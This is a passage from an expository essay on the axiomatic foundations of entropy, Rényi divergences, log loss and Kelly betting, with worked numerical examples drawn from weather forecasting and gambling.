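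Rényi found a simpler proof of the lemma. It takes any whole number N above 1 and subtracts from f the multiple of the logarithm that equals f at N. The difference, g, is additive, and g(N) = 0. Starting from any large n, we can repeatedly round down to a multiple of N and divide by N. Dividing does not change g, and rounding changes it very little while the numbers are large. There are only about log n/log N rounds, so g(n)/log n approaches zero as n grows. Therefore f(n)/log n approaches f(N)/log N. This holds for every N, so the ratio f(N)/log N is always the same.

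Unequal probabilities follow by grouping. Think of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) as the colours of ten equally likely balls, of which six are red, three white and one black. Drawing a ball amounts to drawing a colour and then a ball of that colour, so

log 10 = H + 0.6 log 6 + 0.3 log 3 + 0.1 log 1,

which gives H = 0.898. Continuity extends the formula to probabilities that are not fractions.

However, the chain rule for entropy already contains a plain average, because it weights each follow-up question by the probability of having to ask it. If we square these weights, the expected quadratic loss of an honest forecaster satisfies the rule instead. The loss is 0.54 when computed all at once and 0.48 + 0.16 × 0.375 = 0.54 when computed in two steps. Aczél reports that weights of pᵃ, with a ≠ 1, always give a multiple of Σ p(y)ᵃ − 1. Faddeev's theorem therefore combines additivity along the chain rule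 with the linearity step, and someone who prefers an exponential mean will not accept its main premise.

### How Hartley's entropy survives

Another approach is to require subadditivity, which means the entropy of two questions together never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies. This is reasonable, since a connection between two questions should not add to our uncertainty. Suppose each of two cities has a 20% chance of rain, but it never rains in both. The joint probabilities are then 0.6 for no rain, 0.2 for rain in only the first city, and 0.2 for rain in only the second.

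| Entropy | Both cities together | Sum of the two cities |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley | 1.099 | 1.386 |
| Shannon | 0.950 | 1.001 |
| Order 2 | 0.821 | 0.771 |

The Rényi entropy of order 2 is not subadditive, but Hartley's entropy is. According to Aczél, a measure that is symmetric, additive and subadditive, and that does not change when we add an impossible outcome to the list, must be *a* times Hartley's entropy plus *b* times Shannon's, where neither *a* nor *b* is negative.

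One way to exclude Hartley's entropy is to require that uncertainty approach zero as the probability of one answer approaches one. Hartley's entropy is log 2 for any yes-or-no question whose answers are both possible, even if one has a probability of one in a million.

Another way to exclude Hartley's entropy, which Aczél credits to Forte, is to require subadditivity given the answer to a third question. Suppose a weather front may or may not reach two cities. If it does, each city may be wet or dry, and if it does not, both stay dry. There are five possible combinations for the front and both cities, three for the front and one city, and two for the front alone. Given the answer about the front, Hartley's entropy of the two cities together is log 5 − log 2 = 0.916, which violates the requirement because it exceeds the sum of their separate entropies, 2(log 3 − log 2) = 0.811.

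### Comparing two distributions

Relative entropy is the plain mean, under the true distribution p, of the log ratio log(p/q). Replacing the plain mean with an exponential one gives the Rényi divergence of order t,

log(Σ p(y)ᵗ q(y)¹⁻ᵗ)/(t − 1).

At order 1 the measure is relative entropy, again as a limit, and at infinite order it is the largest log ratio. Which of two forecasts is closer to the truth can depend on the order. In the table, the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

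| Order | Forecast (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | Forecast (0.675, 0.3, 0.025) | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.045 | 0.027 | second |
| 1 | 0.088 | 0.068 | second |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.210 | first |
| Infinite | 0.405 | 1.386 | first |

The second forecast gives the third outcome only a quarter of its true probability, and higher orders penalize this more heavily.

All these divergences satisfy the data processing inequality, which means that processing the data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. For example, suppose two forecasters give dry weather, rain and snow probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The relative entropy between their forecasts is 0.220, but it falls to zero if we record only whether the day was dry.

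In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) ask which divergences satisfy this inequality and are additive over independent experiments. They also require the divergence to be zero between identical distributions and finite whenever the ratio p/q stays within fixed positive bounds. For such pairs, the only possibilities are mixtures of Rényi divergences of orders from 1/2 to infinity, taken from p to q and from q to p. Orders below 1/2 add nothing because they are multiples of higher orders in the opposite direction. Unlike Rényi, Mu and colleagues assume no formula for the divergence.

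Their proof relies on what happens when an experiment is repeated many times. They discuss an example due to Azrieli about finding which of two equally likely hypotheses is true. One experiment reveals the answer half the time and otherwise gives no information. The other always points to one of the hypotheses and is right 90% of the time. When each is run once, neither is better for every purpose, because the first sometimes gives certainty and the second leads to a correct guess more often (90% of the time against 75%). After five runs, the error rates are 1.6% for the first and 0.9% for the second. After ten, they are 0.05% and 0.09%, and with enough runs the first experiment is better for every purpose.

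Mu and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, this happens exactly when the first experiment has the higher Rényi divergence at every order and in both directions. Now let D be any additive divergence that satisfies the data processing inequality. If n runs of experiment P are better for every purpose than n runs of experiment Q, then

n D(P) = D(n runs of P) ≥ D(n runs of Q) = n D(Q).

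Therefore, if one pair of distributions has a higher Rényi divergence than another pair at every order, its value of D is at least as high. This makes D an increasing function of the Rényi divergences, and because D is also additive, it must be a mixture of them.

### More than two distributions

Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, a paper from June 2026, extends the question to several distributions at once and gives a short explanation of why the logarithm appears. Take nonnegative weights α that add up to one, at least two of them positive, and define

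Z = Σ π₁(y)^α₁ × π₂(y)^α₂ × … × π_W(y)^α_W

for the distributions π₁ to π_W. Z is 1 if the distributions are identical, and it multiplies over independent experiments. Proposition 3.1 concerns an additive divergence that satisfies the data processing inequality and depends on the distributions only through Z. If the divergence is φ(Z), additivity requires

φ(ZZ′) = φ(Z) + φ(Z′),

which is the same equation as for an additive local loss, so φ(Z) = −c log Z. Balsubramani uses data processing to exclude the erratic solutions. As with losses, it would be enough to require that a divergence is never negative.

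The proposition explains why every Rényi divergence contains a logarithm, but it does not single out relative entropy. In the general Rényi formula, the logarithm applies to a sum over all outcomes, not to the probability of the outcome that occurred.

Without the assumption about Z, every additive divergence that satisfies the data processing inequality is a mixture of four kinds of building block, if the ratios between the distributions are bounded. The table gives an example of each kind for the distributions (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9).

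| Building block | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No negative weights | −log Σ (π₁π₂π₃)^(1/3) | 0.934 |
| One weight above 1, the others zero or negative | log Σ π₁²/√(π₂π₃) | 2.786 |
| Largest ratio | log max π₁/√(π₂π₃) | 2.890 |
| Relative entropy between a pair | Σ π₁ log(π₁/π₂) | 2.457 |

The first value describes how unlikely it is that equally large samples from the three distributions all contain the outcomes in the same proportions. This probability falls roughly as exp(−0.934N), where N is the total number of draws.

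Balsubramani credits the general theorem to earlier work and adds an independent proof, which shows that none of the four kinds is redundant. Without the restriction to bounded ratios, a measure can meet the requirements and be zero for every bounded set of distributions but positive for normal distributions with different means.

### The cost of an experiment

One further axiom removes every Rényi divergence except relative entropy. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, ask what it should cost to run an experiment that helps to tell several hypotheses apart. They assume that

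- equally informative experiments cost the same;
- the costs of independent experiments add;
- an experiment that takes place with probability α, and otherwise yields nothing, costs α times as much as the full experiment;
- the cost is continuous in a suitable sense.

The cost must then be a weighted sum of the relative entropies between the distributions of results under each ordered pair of hypotheses, with nonnegative weights. Each weight describes how hard the two hypotheses are to distinguish. For a doctor, two viral infections may be harder to tell apart than a viral and a bacterial one.

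The third axiom excludes the other orders. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other, and we measure the loss on a toss by a single divergence.

| Cost measure | Certain toss | Toss with probability 1/2 | Half the cost of a certain toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1/2 | 0.446 | 0.211 | 0.223 |
| Relative entropy | 0.832 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Order 2 | 1.179 | 0.754 | 0.589 |

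The usual continuity conditions contradict the other axioms. In the online appendix to the published version, Pomatto and colleagues consider an experiment that tosses the coin n times with probability 1/n and otherwise does nothing. The second and third axioms imply that this experiment always costs as much as one toss. But it almost never yields any information when n is large, so the usual conditions would require its cost to approach zero as n grows. Pomatto and colleagues instead use a weaker condition, which they show is unnecessary for two hypotheses and conjecture is unnecessary in general.

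Pomatto and colleagues defend the third axiom by showing how a buyer could exploit any other price. At the order 2 prices, a buyer shouldn't pay 0.754 for a toss that takes place half the time, because they could flip a fair coin and buy a certain toss only if their coin lands heads, at an expected cost of 0.589. At the order 1/2 prices, a buyer shouldn't pay 0.446 for a certain toss, because they could keep buying the half-chance toss until it takes place, which takes two attempts and costs about 0.421 on average.

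Both arguments assume that buyers care about the plain average of what they pay. This is sensible for someone who buys many small experiments, but it repeats the linearity step, and a buyer who weighs uncertain costs by an exponential mean has no reason to accept it.

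## What an input is worth

Most of the derivations so far would also work for forecasts without inputs. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) start instead from how much an input improves the best possible forecast. They prove that, with at least three possible outcomes, one requirement forces the measure of this improvement to be the one given by log loss, up to a scale factor.

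### The benefit of an input

Let B(p) be the lowest expected loss that anyone can achieve when the outcomes have distribution p. For the log loss, B(p) is the entropy, and for the quadratic loss it is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose that input x occurs with probability P(x) and changes the distribution of outcomes from p to pₓ. The benefit of knowing the input is then

B(p) − Σ P(x) B(pₓ), summed over all inputs.

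Jiao and colleagues trace this definition to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who used an equivalent one in 1962 to measure the information in an experiment. The loss can be a score for probabilities or the cost of an action, such as leaving crops uncovered. The benefit is never negative, because anyone can ignore the input.

For example, suppose a barometer is equally likely to be falling or rising, and the weather will be rain, hail or dry.

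| Barometer | Rain | Hail | Dry | Best expected log loss | Best expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.040 | 0.625 |
| Falling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.055 | 0.640 |
| Rising | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.340 |

With the barometer, the best expected log loss averages 0.847, a benefit of 0.193, and the best expected quadratic loss averages 0.490, a benefit of 0.135. The weather is slightly harder to forecast when the barometer is falling than without a barometer, but the improvement when it is rising outweighs this on average.

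*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) shows that, under the log loss, the benefit of knowing the input is the mutual information between input and outcome. This equals the average relative entropy between the forecast made with the input and the forecast made without it.

A blurred input is never worth more than a clear one. If someone misreads the barometer one time in ten, its benefit falls from 0.193 to 0.120 under the log loss and from 0.135 to 0.086 under the quadratic loss. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) and *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) prove that blurring never makes an input worth more under any loss. Anyone with the clear input could blur it themselves, so the blurred one cannot allow better decisions. Since every loss meets this requirement, it gives no reason to prefer one loss to another.

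### Simplifying the outcome

The axiom that Jiao and colleagues propose concerns changes to the outcome instead. Let T be a new record of the outcome that meets two conditions:

- once we know the outcome, T tells us nothing more about the input;
- once we know T, the outcome tells us nothing more about the input.

T is then a sufficient record of the outcome, since it keeps everything relevant to the input. The axiom requires that the input's benefit for forecasting T never exceed its benefit for forecasting the original outcome. T must use the original labels so that the same loss applies.

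In the example, rain and hail are equally likely whether the barometer is rising or falling. Recording hail as rain therefore loses no information about the barometer. The chance of "rain" is now 0.8 when the barometer is falling, 0.2 when it is rising and 0.5 when nobody has looked at it.

| | Benefit before merging | Benefit after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Quadratic loss | 0.135 | 0.180 |

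The quadratic loss violates the axiom. Before rain and hail are merged, forecasters must also allow for the even split between them. Under the log loss, this adds log 2 times the probability of a wet day to the best expected loss. The added loss averages 0.347 with or without the barometer, so it cancels when the benefit is calculated. Under the quadratic loss, the split adds half the square of that probability, which is 0.125 without the barometer and averages 0.170 with it. Merging removes both amounts, so the barometer's benefit rises by 0.045.

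T may involve chance, and the theorem depends on this. After merging rain and hail, we could toss a coin for each wet day to decide whether to record "rain" or "hail". The new record would often be wrong about the day, but it would have the same statistical relation to the barometer as the original. The axiom then applies in both directions, so the two benefits must be equal. A companion paper, *Information Measures* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014), explicitly allows random records and makes the same point about measures of the difference between distributions.

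If T could not involve chance, other losses would pass. One is the strictly proper loss

½(1/√q(y) + Σ√q),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Its best expected value is Σ√p, and merging lowers the barometer's benefit from 0.088 to 0.073, as the axiom permits. But tossing the coin raises it back to 0.088, which the axiom forbids.

### From merging to entropy

The proof shows that B must satisfy the chain rule for entropy. With three outcomes, it goes as follows.

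1. As with the free term in Bernardo's theorem, adding an amount a(y) to the loss for each outcome does not change the benefit. We can therefore choose these amounts so that B is zero whenever the outcome is certain.
2. Suppose the input reveals the outcome. Its benefit is then B(p). Relabelling the outcomes loses nothing, so B cannot depend on the order of the probabilities.
3. Now suppose one input guarantees dry weather, while the other, with probability λ, guarantees rain or hail in the ratio t to 1 − t. Recording hail as rain loses nothing relevant to the input. Equating the benefits before and after merging gives

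B(λt, λ(1 − t), 1 − λ) = B(λ, 0, 1 − λ) + λB(t, 1 − t, 0).

4. Write h(t) for B(t, 1 − t, 0). Since the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, we can split them up in two ways, starting with either of two outcomes with probabilities x and y. This gives

h(x) + (1 − x) h(y/(1 − x)) = h(y) + (1 − y) h(x/(1 − y)).

5. This is known as the fundamental equation of information theory. Jiao and colleagues cite a theorem that covers all its measurable solutions, but the answer is easy to find if h has two derivatives. Let u = y/(1 − x) and v = x/(1 − y). Differentiating once in x and once in y, and multiplying by 1 − x − y, gives

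u(1 − u) h″(u) = v(1 − v) h″(v).

6. Since u and v can be any two numbers between 0 and 1, both sides equal a constant, −c. Integrating twice, with h(0) = h(1) = 0, gives h(u) = −c[u log u + (1 − u) log(1 − u)]. Step 3 then makes B equal to c times the entropy.

With more than three outcomes, the same argument applies to any three of them while the other probabilities stay fixed. Swapping outcomes then shows that c is the same throughout.

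Faddeev's theorem assumes the chain rule, whereas here it follows from merging. But the weight λ in step 3 comes from the definition of the benefit, which takes a plain average of losses over the inputs. This is the linearity step again, and the merging axiom is not enough without it. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (Csaba, 2021) studies a family of measures that replace relative entropy with Rényi divergences. These measures are also unaffected by merging, but they are not average reductions in any function B. The measure of order 2 gives the barometer a value of 0.307 both before and after rain and hail are merged.

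### What the theorem fixes

The theorem determines the best achievable expected loss up to scale and an added term Σ p(y) a(y). Since that term cancels, the benefit must be a multiple of the mutual information. When the forecaster already has other inputs, the benefit of an additional one is a multiple of the conditional mutual information, which is the further fall in entropy.

Jiao and colleagues use this to explain why several fields measure influence between time series in the same way. Influence here means how much the past of one series improves forecasts of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Under the axiom, this improvement must be a multiple of what information theorists call directed information and physicists call transfer entropy. The explanation applies only when influence is measured by a fall in expected loss. Clive Granger's original test used the fall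 in expected squared error, which does not satisfy the axiom in general.

The loss itself remains undetermined, although the paper's abstract describes it as coinciding with the log loss. Suppose we square a forecaster's probabilities, rescale them to sum to one, and then apply the log loss. A forecaster who believes (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) can report about (0.37, 0.37, 0.26), which squaring and rescaling turn back into (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The lowest expected loss is still the entropy, so every input has the same benefit as under the log loss, but this new loss is neither proper nor local.

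Requiring the loss to be proper closes this gap. Since entropy generates the log loss, a proper loss must be −c log q(y) + a(y) for forecasts that give every outcome positive probability, so locality follows without being assumed. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, proves a closely related equivalence for regret, the extra expected loss from acting on the wrong distribution. With three or more outcomes, sufficient changes to the record leave regret unchanged exactly when regret is local.

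With only two outcomes, merging them leaves a single outcome, and this loses nothing only if the input was irrelevant. The axiom then requires only that swapping the two labels not change the benefit. Any concave B with B(p, 1 − p) = B(1 − p, p) satisfies this, so the choice of loss is as open as it was for local scores. After we merge rain and hail, the barometer is worth 0.193 under the log loss, 0.18 under the quadratic loss and 0.3 under the share of wrong guesses, and the axiom allows all three losses.

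Even this weak version excludes some ordinary decisions. Suppose failing to warn of a storm gives a loss of 10 and a false alarm gives a loss of 1. If an input is equally likely to put the chance of a storm at 19% or 1%, it is worth 0.445, because the forecaster can skip the warning when the chance is 1%. If we swap the probabilities of storm and calm, the chance of a storm is 81% or 99%. The forecaster should warn in either case, so the input is worth nothing.

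### Who should accept the axiom

The axiom suits someone who wants to know how closely two things are related and has no particular decision in mind. Suppose a botanist measures how much soil type helps predict which plant will grow in a place, and a colleague then divides one species by flower colour, which has nothing to do with soil. It would be odd for this division to make soil less informative, but under the quadratic loss it could, just as separating rain from hail lowers the barometer's benefit from 0.18 to 0.135.

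Jiao and colleagues defend the axiom similarly. They argue that if it failed, the input's benefit would differ between two records that keep the same information about the input, so the benefit would not be well defined. This is a good argument when the choice of record is arbitrary, but a decision maker may have a reason to prefer one.

A farmer loses 10 if hail hits uncovered crops and can cover them for 2. Rain does no harm. Without the barometer, the chance of hail is 25%, so the farmer covers the crops and pays 2. With the barometer, the farmer covers them only when it is falling, and the expected loss drops to 1.5, so the barometer is worth 0.5. If someone records hail as rain, the barometer is worth nothing, because leaving the crops uncovered then carries no loss under the farmer's loss function. It is also worth nothing if someone records rain as hail, because covering the crops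 is then always at least as good as leaving them uncovered.

The merged records keep everything about the barometer but lose the distinction that matters to the farmer. The changes in value therefore don't show that the barometer's worth is ambiguous, since it is exactly 0.5 in the farmer's actual problem. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it is the value of news in some decision problem. The farmer's measure is valid by definition. Many others are valid too, since, as *Changes in Utility as Information* notes, every suitably regular convex function of the probabilities arises from some decision problem.

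A related axiom in economics avoids the farmer's objection. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) studies people for whom information is costly. Its "Invariance under Compression" axiom allows states to be merged only if they have the same payoffs for every available action, so it would not merge rain with hail for the farmer. Within a broad class of cost functions, only multiples of mutual information satisfy the axiom. But this result concerns the cost of acquiring information, not the loss from acting without it. Csaba points out that such invariance treats all states symmetrically, which can be too restrictive when some are harder to tell apart than others.

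Practical limits can also make the axiom fail for someone who would otherwise accept it. Suppose a weather station sends each day's weather as a separate binary message. With three outcomes, the best code uses one bit for the most likely outcome and two for each of the others. The barometer reduces the average message from 1.5 bits to 1.4. If rain and hail are merged, every message takes one bit and the barometer saves nothing. Harremoës explains that whole-number code lengths make the best expected length piecewise linear, so the regret cannot be proportional to relative entropy. Coding many days together removes the effect of rounding. The saving then approaches the mutual information, 0.193 nats or 0.278 bits per day, whether or not rain and hail are merged.

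## Betting on a model's forecasts

The farmer's loss depended on the crops and the price of covering them. For someone who bets on the weather every day and reinvests the winnings, the difference in log loss between two models measures exactly how much better one is than the other. Other bettors may rank the same models differently.

### A gambler with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games before they become public. The teams are evenly matched, so a winning one-dollar bet returns two dollars. Suppose the wire is right 80% of the time.

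Betting everything on the reported winner maximizes expected capital. After 20 games the expected capital is 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 99% chance of being broke. Kelly instead looks for the fraction f of capital that makes it grow fastest in the long run. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the logarithm of capital grows at an average rate per game of

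0.8 log(1 + f) + 0.2 log(1 − f).

This is largest at f = 0.6. A gambler who bets 60% and wins 16 of the 20 games ends with 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47 times the starting sum.

Betting 60% of capital on the reported winner and keeping 40% has the same effect as staking 80% on that team and 20% on the other, because equal bets on both teams cancel. These stakes equal the teams' probabilities of winning. Capital grows at a rate of 0.193 per game, the mutual information between the report and the result.

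For the general case, let o(y) be the odds, meaning the amount returned for each dollar staked on y if y occurs. After seeing input x, the bettor stakes a fraction b(y|x) of their capital on each outcome, and the fractions add up to one. If the bettor believes the model p, the expected logarithm of the return is

Σ p(y|x) log b(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) log o(y).

The stakes affect only the first sum, which is an expected log score. That score is strictly proper, so the best stakes are b(y|x) = p(y|x). The gambler therefore ignores the posted odds, as Kelly notes with some surprise.

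Now suppose two bettors start with equal capital and use models p and q on the same n cases. The odds multiply both their capitals by the same amounts, so the ratio of their final capitals is

[p(y₁|x₁) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ)] / [q(y₁|x₁) × … × q(yₙ|xₙ)].

The ratio of the two bettors' final wealth is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the difference between the models' total log losses. In the running example, the bettor who used Model A ends with 0.125/0.096 = 1.30 times as much money as the one who used Model B, whatever the odds were.

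*A Utility-Based Approach to Some Information Measures* (2007) splits a log bettor's growth rate into three parts. Suppose the first of two outcomes has a true probability of 0.65, both odds are 2, and the bettor's model gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the bettor always knew the result, their capital would grow at a rate of log 2 = 0.693 per bet. Uncertainty about the result lowers this rate by 0.647, the entropy, and using the wrong model lowers it by another 0.061, the relative entropy. The bettor's capital therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.015 per bet.

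### When the bookmaker takes a cut

The odds cancel only if the bettors stake all their capital. This is no restriction when Σ 1/o(y) = 1, because a bettor who spreads money over the outcomes in proportion to 1/o(y) gets exactly that money back whichever outcome occurs, as if it had been kept in cash. When the bookmaker takes a cut, the sum is above 1 and spreading money this way loses some of it, so keeping cash can be better.

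Suppose both odds are 1.8. A log bettor who believes (0.5, 0.5) doesn't bet at all. By Kelly's formula, one who believes (0.8, 0.2) stakes 55% on the first outcome and keeps the rest, which multiplies their capital by 1.44 after a win and 0.45 after a loss. If the first outcome occurs in 20 of 30 cases, this bettor ends with half their starting capital, less than the one who never bet. Yet these results are 1.27 times as likely under (0.8, 0.2) as under (0.5, 0.5).

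### Which bettors rank models by likelihood

Friedman and Sandow (2003), in *Learning Probabilistic Models*, consider bettors who maximize the expected value of any suitable utility function U, not only the logarithm. They score a model by the average utility of the payoffs on test data to a bettor who believes the model and has one dollar to stake on each case. For a single case this score is proper, because bettors can't expect to gain by acting on beliefs they don't hold.

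Friedman and Sandow (2006), in *Utility functions that lead to the likelihood ratio as a relative model*, prove that this measure ranks two models by their likelihood ratio if and only if U is a generalized logarithm,

U(W) = a log(W − g) + b, with a greater than zero.

Here W is the payoff, and g must be less than B = 1/Σ(1/o(y)), the payoff a bettor can guarantee by staking in proportion to 1/o(y).

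The "if" part follows from the best stakes. A bettor with this utility spends g/B to guarantee a payoff of g, and stakes the rest in proportion to the probabilities. The payoff is then

W = g + (1 − g/B) p(y|x) o(y).

Subtracting g and taking the logarithm gives a log p(y|x) plus terms that are the same for every model. For example, with even odds and g = 0.5, a bettor who believes (0.8, 0.2) receives 1.3 if the first outcome occurs and 0.7 if the second does. A bettor with negative g is willing to go into debt by up to |g|.

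The "only if" part can start from a single input with at least three outcomes and fixed odds.

1. Take two models p and q, and let d(y) be the utility from using p minus the utility from using q when y occurs. If outcome y makes up a share f(y) of the data, average utility favours p when Σ f(y) d(y) is positive, and the likelihood favours p when Σ f(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) is positive. The two sums have the same sign for all data only if d(y) = k log(p(y)/q(y)), with k positive.
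2. Differences in utility add up when we go from p to q and then to a third model, and so do the log ratios. This forces k to be the same for every pair. The utility when y occurs is therefore k log p(y) + c(y).
3. Since U is increasing, the payoff when y occurs depends only on p(y), and so does the stake on y. The stakes always add up to one. If we move probability between two outcomes and leave the others alone, the sum of the two stakes cannot change. This is Cauchy's equation with added constants, so the stake on y is m p(y) + n(y), with the same m for every outcome.
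4. The payoff is W = o(y)[m p(y) + n(y)]. Solving for p(y) and substituting into step 2 gives U(W) = k log(W − g) plus a constant, where g = o(y) n(y). Because the bettor has one utility function for all outcomes, g is the same for each.

Step 3 fails with two outcomes, because the stakes only have to satisfy one equation for each pair p and 1 − p. One counterexample is the utility 2 log sin(πW/4), for payoffs W between 0 and 2. At even odds, someone who gives the first outcome probability p chooses the payoff for which sin²(πW/4) = p, so their utility is exactly the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. They therefore rank models by likelihood, even though they stake about 70% of their money on an outcome they consider 80% likely. To exclude this utility, we need either a third outcome or to require that the rankings match the likelihood at other odds too.

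### A square-root bettor

A bettor with utility √W is less risk-averse than a log bettor. Their best stakes are proportional to p(y)² o(y), or to p(y)² when the odds are equal. Suppose the odds are 2 on each of two outcomes, and the first outcome occurs 13 times in 20. One new model, A, assigns the outcomes probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and another, B, assigns them (0.8, 0.2).

With model A, the bettor stakes half on each outcome and always gets the dollar back, so the average utility is 1. With model B, the stakes are 0.64/0.68 = 0.941 and 0.059. The payoffs are 1.882 and 0.118, with square roots of 1.372 and 0.343, so the average utility is

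0.65 × 1.372 + 0.35 × 0.343 = 1.012.

The square-root bettor therefore does better with B. But A's likelihood is 1.36 times as high, and a log bettor does better with A.

| Average utility | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, odds 2 and 2 | 0 | −0.015 | A |
| Square root, odds 2 and 2 | 1 | 1.012 | B |
| Log, odds 4/3 and 4 | −0.021 | −0.036 | A |
| Square root, odds 4/3 and 4 | 0.981 | 0.967 | A |

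In the last two rows, only the odds change. The gap between the models stays at 0.015 for the log bettor, but the square-root bettor now prefers A.

At equal odds, the square-root bettor's utility is proportional to the spherical score, so the two give the same ranking of models.

If A and B were the only models available, maximum likelihood would select A, which the square-root bettor would find too cautious. *Economic Interpretation of Probabilities Estimated by Maximum Likelihood or Score* makes the general point that maximum likelihood selects, from all the probabilities a given model could produce, those that would have earned a log bettor the most on the data used for fitting. These probabilities can be too conservative or too bold for people with other attitudes to risk.

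The log and the square root belong to a larger family. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (2019) evaluates bets by the logarithm of a power mean of the return, with an exponent β. Kelly's criterion has β = 0, and the square-root bettor has β = 1/2. A bettor with β = 1 maximizes expected return, and for any β ≥ 1 it is optimal to put everything on one outcome. Bettors with negative β are more cautious than Kelly's. At even odds, a bettor with β = −1 stakes in proportion to √p(y), so the stakes under model B are 0.667 and 0.333. *A Utility-Based Approach* notes that in the limit of infinite risk aversion, the bettor takes the guaranteed payoff whatever the model's forecast, so no model can outperform another.

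This power mean of returns is an exponential mean of their logarithms, the kind of average that leads to Rényi's measures. *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (2026) interprets these measures in terms of betting by gamblers with different degrees of risk aversion.

### Separate dollars and reinvested ones

Kelly uses the logarithm because it is "additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it. He denies that it describes how much the gambler values money. In an endless series of games, a gambler who maximizes the growth rate will almost surely get ahead of anyone who bets other fixed fractions, and stay ahead.

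This depends on reinvestment. Kelly shows why with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and he will almost surely get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. The next table shows the results with and without reinvestment for the data in the square-root example.

| Stakes on the two outcomes | Total from 20 separate dollars | One dollar reinvested 20 times |
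|---|---|---|
| Model A, any of these bettors (0.5, 0.5) | 20.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B, log bettor (0.8, 0.2) | 23.60 | 0.74 |
| Model B, square-root bettor (0.941, 0.059) | 25.29 | 0.001 |
| Everything on the first outcome (1, 0) | 26.00 | 0 |

When each bet is made with a separate dollar, even the log bettor makes more money from B than from A. The preference for A appears only when the returns are multiplied.

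Reinvestment therefore explains the logarithm for an investor, whose returns multiply. The results of a weather service's daily forecasts don't compound in this way. Judging its models as if it reinvested its stakes assumes that the models' probabilities should be multiplied, and someone who doubts the use of the likelihood would question that assumption.

Friedman and Sandow's theorem assumes that people rank models by likelihood and identifies their utility functions. It doesn't give anyone a reason to have logarithmic utility, but it is useful to bettors who know their own attitude to risk. For example, a bettor with square-root utility can conclude from it that likelihood is the wrong measure for them.

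*A Utility-Based Approach* gives a related result that comes closer to an independent reason for using the logarithmic loss. Someone who bets on model q when p is true loses some expected utility, and this loss is the same at all odds, for every p and q, only if the utility is a generalized logarithm. The requirement that the loss in expected utility be the same at all odds is stated without logarithms or likelihoods. It suits someone who has to publish one evaluation of a model for users who face different odds, but a bettor who knows the odds doesn't need it. It also assumes that all the users are bettors with the same utility function, and that a plain average of utilities is the right summary.

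Another argument needs neither reinvestment nor logarithmic utility. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988) proves that the investment with the highest expected logarithm is also the best choice in many competitive games, even single-round ones. Suppose two bettors with one dollar each want to finish ahead, and the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2). If one stakes 0.8 and 0.2, the other can stake 0.81 and 0.19 and finish slightly ahead 80% of the time. The first bettor can prevent this by exchanging the dollar beforehand for a random sum drawn uniformly between zero and two dollars. This fair exchange leaves the rival with at most an even chance of finishing ahead.

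The proof takes one line. If the first bettor stakes the true probabilities p(y) and the rival stakes b(y), the ratio of the rival's payoff to the first bettor's, before the random exchange, averages

Σ p(y) × b(y)/p(y) = Σ b(y) = 1.

The chance that this ratio exceeds a random number between zero and two is at most half the ratio's average. The argument supports staking in proportion to the true probabilities, but it gives no way to compare two models when both are wrong.

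### Evidence that multiplies

Likelihood ratios average 1 when the model in the denominator is true, which also matters for testing. Suppose a tester measures the evidence against a model P₀ by multiplying in a new factor as each observation arrives. If P₀ is true and each new factor averages at most 1, then by Ville's inequality the chance that the product ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c, however often the tester checks it.

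Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated 10,000 series of tosses of a fair coin. They stopped each series when the likelihood ratio in favour of a coin with a 65% chance of heads reached 20, or after 500 tosses. The ratio reached 20 in 4.2% of the series, within the 5% limit. When they replaced the 65% with the probability of heads that best fitted the tosses so far, without correcting for the fitting, the ratio reached 20 in 22.5% of the series.

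They also claim that log loss is the only strictly proper loss that produces evidence of this kind. For a loss L, they define the evidence from one observation as

exp(L(P₀, y) − L(P₁, y)),

and require its average under P₀ to be exactly 1 for every alternative P₁. The uniqueness claim is correct for continuous losses, and a short argument proves it. Write v(P, y) for exp(−L(P, y)). The requirement is then

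Σ P₀(y) v(P₁, y)/v(P₀, y) = 1 for every P₁.

For a fixed P₀, the values v(P₁, y) must satisfy this linear equation. A strictly proper loss gives different values for different forecasts, so there are enough forecasts to determine the coefficients P₀(y)/v(P₀, y), which must be the same for every P₀. If we call them w(y), then L(P, y) = −log P(y) + log w(y), which is the log loss plus a free term that depends only on y.

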